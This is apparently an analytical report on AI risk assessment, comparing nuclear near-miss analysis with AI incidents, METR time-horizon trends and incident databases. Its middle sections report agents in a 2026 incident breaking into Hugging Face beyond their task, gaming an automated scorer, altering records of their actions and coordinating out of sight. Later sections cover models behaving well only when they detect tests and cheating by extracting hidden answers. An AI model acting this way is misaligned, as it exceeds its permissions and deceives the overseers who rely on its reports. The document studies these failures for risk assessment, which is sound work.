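On 10 August 2020, for example, a storm hit the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. Winds well over 100 miles an hour damaged all six of its connections to the power grid. The reactor shut down, and two emergency diesel generators powered the cooling equipment for about 25 hours. Storm debris clogged a filter in the water system that cooled one of the generators, and staff routed the water around it. No radiation escaped.

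Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, entered the power loss and the clogged filter into the plant's model as certain. He left the generators, the pumps and most of the staff's actions with their ordinary chances of failing. He then added up the probabilities of the combinations of failures that would have ended in core damage. In the most probable combination, which made up about 35% of the total, both generators would have failed, then two separate emergency cooling systems, and nobody would have been able to restore power within half an hour. The total probability of core damage was about one in 1,250, with a range from one in 10,000 to one in 500.

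The result depended heavily on portable backup pumps and generators that the plant kept for a long blackout and never had to use. Without them, the probability would have been 78 in 10,000, almost ten times higher. Hunter had no settled failure rates for this equipment, so he tripled the rates for permanently installed machines. These crude inputs were good enough because he tested how much they affected the result. Doubling the rates instead of tripling them lowered it by 3%, and multiplying them by ten raised it by 57%.

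A close call does not have to raise the estimated risk. The plant's model already included storms that cut off the power, so another one was no surprise. The event did expose gaps in the model. For example, it could not represent staff bypassing a clogged filter, so Hunter added that possibility. After a near miss, an AI panel can likewise correct its understanding of the safeguards first and then see whether the estimate changes.

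The programme also gives a good reason not to rely on the number of near misses alone. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, found ten precursors in 2024, when the NRC received 165 event reports. Over ten years there were 74, but two of them, including the one at Duane Arnold, made up about 65% of the total risk. A regulator who tracked only the number of precursors would have given the Duane Arnold storm the same weight as a broken generator.

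### What such a calculation would need for AI

Analysts can judge how far a single event should move a reactor's risk assessment because they have a model of each plant. The model lists the barriers between an ordinary fault and a damaged core, and the combinations of failures that would get past them. No AI company has published anything comparable for the route from a misbehaving agent to a serious loss of control.

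Nuclear plants test their emergency generators every month, so engineers know roughly how often one fails to start. Nobody has similar long-run figures for how often an AI company's monitoring misses a misbehaving agent, or how often staff fail to shut one down in time. Companies could start collecting them by staging misbehaviour and counting how often the monitoring misses it.

Reactor analysts also agree that they want to prevent core damage, which is a physical state, while experts still define loss of control over AI in different ways.

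An invented example shows how these numbers would help the panel. Suppose it expects ten break-ins by AI agents over five years, and three barriers stand between each break-in and a serious loss of control. If the barriers fail independently 10%, 20% and 10% of the time, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2% of break-ins. Over ten break-ins, the chance of at least one such failure is 2.0%, which matches the panel's original estimate. The panel could then see which barrier to improve. If the monitoring barrier failed 5% of the time instead of 10%, the risk would halve.

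The multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently. An agent that gets past one barrier may have learned something that helps with the next, or may have disabled a system on which the other barriers depend. If the second and third barriers each fail half the time once the first has failed, the chance per break-in is 2.5%, and the chance over ten break-ins is 22%. Nuclear analysts face this problem too. At Duane Arnold, the same debris threatened the filters for both generators, so Hunter raised the probability that both would clog together. Unlike debris, AI agents may look for a way through, and their ability to find one changes with each new model, so last year's failure rates can mislead in a way that last year's generator tests usually don't.

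### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented case so far of AI agents working against their developers' intentions in the real world. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the trouble began in May in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. With no human directing the individual steps, agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems.

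The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible test tasks. They were looking for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had not set up that check.

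Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained some altered actions. The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat and they were generally inclined to help one another.

An assessor should count all of this as one event. The 700 attackers ran on a small number of models and passed each other instructions, so they are not 700 separate pieces of evidence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, was surprised by the scale, the messaging, the agents' motives, their willingness to help each other and the altered records, but these are not five separate updates either. Once it was clear that hundreds of agents could talk to each other, their cooperation was less surprising than it would have been on its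 own.

The evidence also has limits, which the table sets beside what the investigators observed.

| What investigators observed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Agents broke into another company's systems without human direction | Whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances |
| Agents knew that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway | How their training produced this behaviour |
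| About 7% of transcripts contained altered actions, all on a small scale | Whether larger alterations escaped detection |
| Many agents' runs ended together around the start of 12 July | Why they ended |
| Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July | How long the attack would otherwise have continued |

The last two rows complicate a near-miss analysis. Hugging Face's defences held in the end, but by then the attack had slowed because the runs of all the main coordinators had ended. If those runs stopped for some unrelated reason, luck helped limit the attack. In the NRC's method, an analyst would use the ordinary probability that the runs would not have stopped, but nobody knows what that probability is.

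METR also describes limits on its investigation. OpenAI chose the period and could remove confidential information, although METR says its report notes any cut that was important to its conclusions. The investigators worried that too harsh a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected some of their wording. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI models that were often unreliable, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OpenAI's experiments. These limits are a reason to give a little less weight to what the investigators did not find, but they don't make the main facts doubtful.

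### How the UN panel handled it

The UN panel published its brief on the attack on 21 September. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't be sure of steering, limiting or shutting down an AI system that acts on its own. The brief separates what happened from what might happen with more capable agents, and does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The panel adds that uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable, and that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop stronger ones.

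*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), an announcement by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives two interpretations. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are falling behind. The more serious concern is that the way companies now train agents can give them goals of their own, so that they deliberately ignore safety instructions and hide what they do. Bengio says in the announcement that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it all came together in a real system.

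Separating observations from predictions lets readers who disagree about the future still agree on the facts. But it also leaves governments with the hardest step, choosing the ratio. An official who accepts every sentence of the brief could choose 1.5 or 12. Bengio's three conditions do not settle the choice either, because assessors still have to judge how often all three would occur together without a disaster following.

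### Two readings of the same facts

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gives the alarming reading, which is her personal view and not METR's. Six months earlier, the typical public example of an AI system cheating was a single agent that edited its own tests. Compared with that, she writes, this attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. She adds that the agents in this attack hardly tried to deceive people but later ones might, so the next warning may be harder to see.

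Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, disagrees in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*. She argues that OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident. She says talk of autonomous machines suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. A guest on PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* similarly blamed poor isolation and monitoring. One agent had written that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and no monitoring system acted on it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described the agents as a series of "AI civilisations", which Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, called anthropomorphic.

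Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, is somewhere in between. He told Scientific American that the incident shows the problem of misspecified goals, where developers reward a system for something slightly different from what they want.

Both readings explain part of what happened. Weak isolation explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why over 90% of those already active on the message board joined an attack they knew was out of bounds. Rewarding agents for passing tests and then giving them impossible ones could explain that without any lasting hostile aim. Cotra's "50% of the way" also describes a distance, and the second half may be much harder than the first. Agents would have to deceive investigators who were looking for them and survive attempts to shut them down, and nobody saw these agents do either.

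The engineering reading is reassuring only if companies prevent the next such accident. If a leading company neglected basic precautions with agents this capable, others may too. A panel that accepts Khlaaf's account could leave its loss-of-control figure almost unchanged and still raise its figure for cyberattack, because agents that enter other companies' systems by accident still do damage.

METR wants future investigations to establish some of the facts that would distinguish between the readings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these include whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether the agents would have gone further. The next table lists observations that a panel could look for by the end of 2027 to help answer such questions. The probabilities are invented.

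| Observation | Probability on the alarming reading | Probability on the engineering reading | Ratio if seen | Ratio if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents coordinate against instructions again, at a company with strict isolation and tasks that can be completed | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.67 |
| Investigators find agents hiding their actions from people, as well as from automated scorers | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.74 |
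| Investigators trace the behaviour to a few training runs, and retraining removes it | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| When researchers recreate the July conditions, the agents refuse to do more serious harm | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | 2 |

A member who thinks the two readings equally likely would raise the probability of the alarming one to 80% if agents coordinated again under strict isolation, and lower it to 40% if the deadline passed without such a case. The panel shouldn't multiply all four ratios together because the rows are not independent. For example, agents that hide from people would also be harder to trace to a training run.

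Only the developers can provide much of this evidence, because they have the training records and outsiders cannot recreate the July conditions without the models. METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. If this continues, the two sides could still be arguing from the same facts at the end of 2027.

### What quiet periods show

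The probabilities that make an event alarming also determine how reassuring its absence is. The invented panel gave a break-in a probability of 0.6 if a serious loss of control is coming and 0.2 if it isn't. If no break-in happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and the estimate falls from 2% to 1.0%. A break-in would raise the estimate by more than that, but the panel thought one only 21% likely beforehand, so the expected change is zero.

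The full reduction applies only if the panel would certainly have heard about a break-in. Suppose half of all break-ins stay secret. A reported break-in still has a ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3, so it raises the estimate as much as before. The absence of a report now has a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or 0.78, and lowers the estimate only to 1.6%.

Secrecy weakens the evidence more if it depends on the danger itself. Suppose the probability of a break-in is 0.6 if a serious loss of control is coming and 0.2 if it isn't. Suppose also that companies whose models are heading for a serious loss of control reveal only 20% of their break-ins, because they have more to hide, while other companies reveal 60%. The panel would then hear of a break-in with a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 in the first case and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 in the second, so neither a report nor silence should change its assessment.

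The attack on Hugging Face shows that a lack of reported incidents can be misleading. OpenAI has said that its agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May, but the public learned about this only after the attack in July. An assessor who was reassured by the lack of reports in June would not have known that this was already happening.

Safety tests have a similar problem, because models can sometimes tell that they are in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that models misbehaved less when they noticed. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, where a dangerous model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary test runs and a safe one never does. If researchers run 100 tests and see nothing wrong, the results for three levels of awareness are:

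| How often a dangerous model recognises a test and behaves well | Chance that it passes all 100 runs | New estimate that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| In nine runs out of ten | 61% | 13% |
| Always | 100% | 20% |

Additional tests help only slowly in the middle row, and in the bottom row a million clean runs would be no more informative than one. The panel therefore needs to know how realistic the tests were before it considers how many the model passed.

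METR found clear signs of altered actions in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from July, all of them obvious small-scale trials. Its automated search missed at least a few other cases, and a more skilful alteration would be designed to be harder to find. So it is only mildly reassuring that nobody found a large alteration.

Companies can make a quiet period more informative by secretly staging break-ins and counting how many their monitoring catches. If it catches nine out of ten and companies publish everything it finds, a quiet period would lower the invented estimate from 2% to 1.1%, almost the full reduction. Staged break-ins only include tricks that people have already thought of, so the detection rate for new ones is probably lower.

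## Comparing new capability results with long-run trends

New AI models break records every few weeks, but a record should change the risk assessment only if it came earlier or later than the assessors expected. To judge this, they need a long-run trend, a prediction from it, and an estimate of the measurement error.

### How METR measures progress

The best-known trend uses time horizons, METR's name for the task lengths discussed earlier. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

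According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on its tasks. If nobody has finished a task, it estimates the length instead. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)*

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success, and *β* sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* is about 12 hours and *β* is roughly 0.6. The curve therefore gives the model an 80% chance of success on a task of about 70 minutes.

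### Drawing the line

If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Analysts plot the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fit the closest straight line:

*log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date*

The slope *b* is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1 ÷ *b* days. METR also tried fitting a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and a straight line through the raw horizons. For models released up to March 2025, the exponential trend fitted much better than either.

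A trend estimate needs many models, because comparing only neighbouring ones can mislead. A table METR (2026) published in January gives time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, which were released between February and November 2025. The doubling time was 50 days from the first model to the second, 137 from the second to the third, and 188 from the third to the fourth. Over the whole nine months it was about 113 days, but someone who compared only the last two models would have concluded that progress was slowing sharply. The measurements are also too imprecise to show a slowdown, since METR's interval for GPT-5 alone runs from 117 to 480 minutes.

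### Choosing where to start

The same January table gives three doubling times, depending on which models the analyst includes.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

These three rates soon lead to very different forecasts. The first mixes two versions of the test, because METR did not run the newer version on its three oldest models. The second has an interval of 107 to 161 days. The table gives no interval for the third, which depends on the fewest models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's original paper from March 2025, had already suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, but that suggestion rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

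An analyst who starts measuring an uneven line where it becomes steep will always find a steep trend. A later start date is more convincing if there is a reason for it outside the graph. One such reason is that developers began to put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget. If so, the reason for starting in 2024 is also a reason not to extend the 89-day trend very far.

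The time-horizon scale may also exaggerate the speed-up. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's newer tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later. Much of the rapid growth since 2024 was therefore in the easy part of the scale.

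### When the test changes

A measured trend can change because the test changed. For its current test, Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but measure a slightly different trend. If the invented national panel had noted 165 days at one review and 131 at the next, it might have mistaken the revision for an acceleration. It should compare new figures only with figures for old models rerun on the new test.

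In March 2026 METR corrected a penalty in its fitting procedure that had made every model's curve too flat, raising the horizons of the strongest models and lowering those of the weakest. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). This is about a third of a doubling, compared with nearly eight doublings between the start of 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5, so it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days. A 20% error matters much more when a panel compares a single new model with a prediction. *Old/New* (Poleg) reports a later fit to METR's data, with doubling times of 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

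The shortage of long tasks is a bigger limitation. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. A model that can do most of the tasks leaves little information about what it can't do, and its horizon then depends heavily on how analysts process the data. METR tried several methods on Claude Opus 4.6:

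| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published figure | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row seems paradoxical in that a model that did better on easy tasks would get a shorter horizon. This happens because the fitted curve flattens when a strong model occasionally fails a very easy task, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The third row depends mostly on a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the change mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

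These adjustments all lower the horizon, but others would raise it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included people's failed attempts at the tasks, which METR leaves out, and horizons rose by 28–47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. This is expected because an error that affects all models equally does not change the doubling time. If every task took people half as long as METR estimates, for example, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affects only long tasks would change the doubling time, for example if METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

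Cheating by the models is a newer source of error. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts, so a panel could not use it as an ordinary point on the trend line.

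METR's 20 November update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Could one result show a departure?

Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, came about two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, the prediction is 12 × 2^(2 ÷ doubling time in months):

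| Doubling time | Predicted horizon after two months |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 15 hours |
| 4 months | 17 hours |
| 89 days | 19 hours |

METR's interval for Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours. It contains all three predictions, so the result does not rule any of them out. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three predictions are above that limit.

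The odds rule shows that the panel could learn little from the Mythos result. If the panel takes the interval at face value, as a 95% range around a central estimate of about 22 hours on the logarithmic scale, the result is 1.4 times as probable under the 89-day trend as under the seven-month trend. A panel that thought the two trends equally likely should then raise the probability of the faster one from 50% to 58%. If it put the chance of a severe AI-enabled cyberattack at 10% under the slow trend and 17% under the fast one, its overall estimate of that risk would rise by about half a percentage point.

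With this much error, a single result in the middle of the range predicted by an 89-day doubling time can exclude a seven-month doubling time only once the two predictions are about 2.5 times apart. That takes about seven months. Separating 89 days from four months takes about 15 months. Results from several models can do it sooner, but only if their errors are at least partly independent, and models that take the same test share many of the same errors.

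As with its indicators, the panel should write down its prediction and range before each major release. A result counts as a possible departure from the trend if it falls outside the range and stays there under another reasonable analysis of the data. The panel should then wait to see whether later models, preferably from another company, confirm it.

### The British cyber trend

The AI Security Institute has shown this kind of restraint in its work on cyberattacks. It tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, and it first estimated that this length doubled every eight months. It later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raises annual growth from 2.8 times to almost six times. Two newer models then exceeded both trends, but the institute said in May 2026 that it was too early to call this a new trend.

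The results above the line could mean a single jump in progress or a permanent speed-up. Suppose a model's horizon is twice what the 4.7-month trend predicts. After a single jump, models released six months later would still be at about twice the prediction. If the doubling time had instead shortened to three months, they would be at more than three times the prediction. The panel can't tell the two apart at first, but in both cases current models are more capable than it thought. So it can raise its estimate of present danger immediately and wait before changing its forecast of growth.

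A single passed test, such as the Zero Energy result, is harder to place on a trend line because it shows that the model's skill is above some level but not how far above.

### An index that stayed close to trend

Epoch AI, a research group, combines models' scores on many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, so the index is less sensitive to the oddities of any one test. A steady rise in points corresponds to exponential growth in ability. Epoch puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that progress on OpenAI's own version of the index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

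These two rates are close, considering that they come from different versions of the index and cover different periods. The index therefore gives little support to the idea that public models suddenly began improving faster. The public mood changed far more over the same months. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who was speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people.

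Progress that stays on trend can still be fast. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that about five index points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and horizons would grow about sevenfold in a year. An assessor who had expected threefold growth would have to revise the risk picture even though the index had stayed on trend.

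By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, as described earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for this estimate. On Anthropic's own index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated that AI assistance accounted for around 80% of the speed-up, though it was very unsure of that number. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look like an acceleration.

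The two indices may differ partly because of their coverage. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone are consistent with an unchanged pace, apart from one step up at Mythos, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Naam answers that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company can double its pace while the best model in the world improves at the usual rate. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in computing power, at least, was not the cause. Outsiders can't settle this because of Anthropic's redactions.

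For a national panel, the right measure depends on the pathway. Criminals mostly use models they can buy or download, so the public trend is more relevant to cyberattacks. Loss of control could begin with an unreleased model inside a company, so the internal trend matters more for that pathway.

### What the sceptics say

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, objects that METR's graph of the length of tasks AI can complete requires only 50% success and covers only software tasks. METR replies that the task lengths at 80% success are much shorter but follow a very similar trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that inference because its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most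 jobs involve other people and unclear goals. In METR's follow-up work, AI performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of automatic tests scoring it.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a more detailed case with data from inside AI companies. By his calculation, models are 80% reliable on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 to 41 times longer. Naam accepts that exponential growth would close a large gap fairly quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. But he mainly argues that the real-world figure is growing much more slowly than the benchmark figure, so the gap is widening.

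OpenAI's numbers partly support him. *Research acceleration* reports how often OpenAI's agents completed research tasks on their own in March and October 2026. METR's curve can convert these success rates into rough time horizons if the typical task in each length band falls in the middle of that band.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
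| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. This last row is the least certain, because the curve has to extend from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, but it agrees with Naam's figure. Agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but they did not become dependable at short ones. Their success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

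These percentages may understate progress. OpenAI warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. People who trust a tool more tend to give it harder work, so the success rate can stay flat while the tool gets better. The figures also come from a single company, which chose the categories and judged the results, but they are still the most relevant evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research.

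Judgement seems to be the weakest area. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the November update. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised and that much more work was needed.

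Which measure is better depends on the pathway. An intruder in a computer network learns immediately whether an attempt has worked, so tests with checkable answers are a reasonable guide to the cyberattack pathway. Researchers learn only after months whether they chose a good direction, so the real-world figures are a better guide to whether AI will soon improve itself with little human help.

### Why a capability trend is not a harm trend

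An attacker doesn't need a reliable tool. If agents complete an intrusion 13% of the time, a company would not use them for routine work, but a criminal who tried ten times would have a 75% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. They probably are not. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying helps only with the last group.

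Whether a capable model leads to actual harm also depends on whether criminals learn to use it and decide it is better than their existing methods, and on whether the developer blocks them. A simple calculation with invented numbers multiplies the share of criminals who use AI, the share of attempts that get past the developer's safeguards, and the chance that an attempt succeeds.

| | Criminals using AI | Attempts that get past safeguards | Success per attempt | Harm (first year = 1) |
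|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1 |
| Second year, stronger safeguards | 15% | 20% | 60% | 1.8 |
| Second year, no safeguards | 15% | 100% | 60% | 9 |

Capability triples in both versions of the second year, but harm less than doubles with stronger safeguards and grows ninefold if criminals switch to open models, which they can run without the developer's controls. A capability trend can therefore overstate or understate the growth in harm.

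Attackers also choose whether to use a new ability. A gang that already earns enough from stolen passwords has little reason to try an autonomous agent, and a state may develop an AI-enabled attack and keep it for a war. In both cases, capability could grow for years with little visible harm, then harm could rise quickly when incentives changed. The panel can reduce this uncertainty by tracking each link between capability and harm separately. It could ask security firms what share of the intrusions they investigate involved AI agents, and ask testers every quarter how long it takes to get past the leading models' safeguards.

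## What counts of AI incidents can and cannot show

Three public databases publish running totals of AI incidents, which seem to be the simplest way to check whether more capable AI is doing more harm. All three totals are growing, but the largest is about 12 times the size of the others.

| Database | What one entry is | Latest total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A documented case in which AI caused or nearly caused harm | Entry numbers up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 | 233 incidents in 2024, 362 in 2025 |
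| OECD Monitor | A news event that language models label as an incident or a hazard | About 19,565 in early December 2026 | Roughly 25 to 33 entries a day since mid-September |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An entry from the AI Incident Database, sorted by risk and severity | 1,600 in November 2026 | Follows the AI Incident Database |

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a case, and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough to include it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports 362 incidents in the database for 2025, 55% more than in 2024. According to Booth (2026), a TIME journalist, reports had already grown by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, so the 2025 figure doesn't show much acceleration.

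The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is larger because software searches the news for it every day. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database and adds no incidents of its own. The tracker covered entries up to number 1116 in June 2025 (AI Incident Tracker, 2025) and has grown since then only because the database has. Increases in the tracker's and the database's totals are therefore not independent evidence.

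Pooling the collections doesn't solve this. The German register ai-incidents.eu opened in October 2026 with 25,824 records from seven collections, including the OECD's and the AI Incident Database. Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* warns that several records can describe the same event.

### Why the totals disagree

Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the OECD's total includes hazards. Of the nine entries on the Monitor dated 2 December, six were hazards. Five of those were only warnings, such as Elon Musk saying that AI could wipe out humanity and the Greek prime minister telling students about deepfakes. Each entry counts equally, so a speech can add as much to the total as a robbery.

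Hazards explain only part of the gap. Stanford HAI's chart of the Monitor covers only incidents, which averaged 326 a month in the six months to January 2026. The AI Incident Database added 108 entries from November to January, or 36 a month (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The rest of the gap comes mostly from how each organisation collects cases. The OECD's software works in many languages, while the database's editors work more slowly and rely more on English-language media.

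The AI Incident Database numbers entries in the order editors add them, which may be years after the event, so a rise in new entries may not mean a rise in incidents. The database added 101 entries from August to October 2025 (Atherton lists numbers 1153 to 1253), 108 and 109 in the next two three-month periods, and 148 from May to July 2026. Of the first 122 entries in the last batch, only 41 describe events from those three months, and 47 describe events from 2025 or earlier.

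Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, and they make up 38% of the increase over the previous quarter. Daniel Atherton, who compiles the roundups, had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs, because they partly reflect what he and his colleagues were researching.

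Totals for past years also change. Cybernews researchers found 346 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, according to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*, and Stanford HAI later found 362. Editors keep adding incidents to earlier years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The most recent year is therefore the least complete, which makes growth look slower than it was.

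The OECD's total can even fall. It was about 17,629 entries when the newest was dated 14 September 2026, but about 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September. The OECD is relabelling its older entries, which may explain the drop.

Counting only serious incidents would avoid some of these problems, but people disagree about which ones are serious. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With revised instructions, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 matched the experts' final verdicts at least as well as the experts had matched each other. But the researchers revised the instructions using the same ten incidents, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would rate the other 1,590. They plan to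 reclassify the whole database, which may change past severity figures without any new harm.

### The OECD's change of method

In November 2024 the OECD began using general-purpose language models to identify incidents under its current definitions. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the old method, in which a smaller model, trained on 766 examples of incidents and 996 similar sentences that were not incidents, searched news articles. The old definition was also looser. It included potential harm and "deviations from expected performance", and it treated even a simple statistical credit score as AI.

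In testing, 89% of the events the old model flagged were real incidents, and it found 90% of the real incidents. But 245 of the 339 test examples were real incidents, compared with only a few in a hundred AI news events. The published percentages imply that the model wrongly flagged about 27 of the other 94 examples. Those examples were deliberately difficult, so the test doesn't show how often the model was wrong on ordinary news. It also identified the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time, which makes old trends in specific types, such as psychological harm, unreliable.

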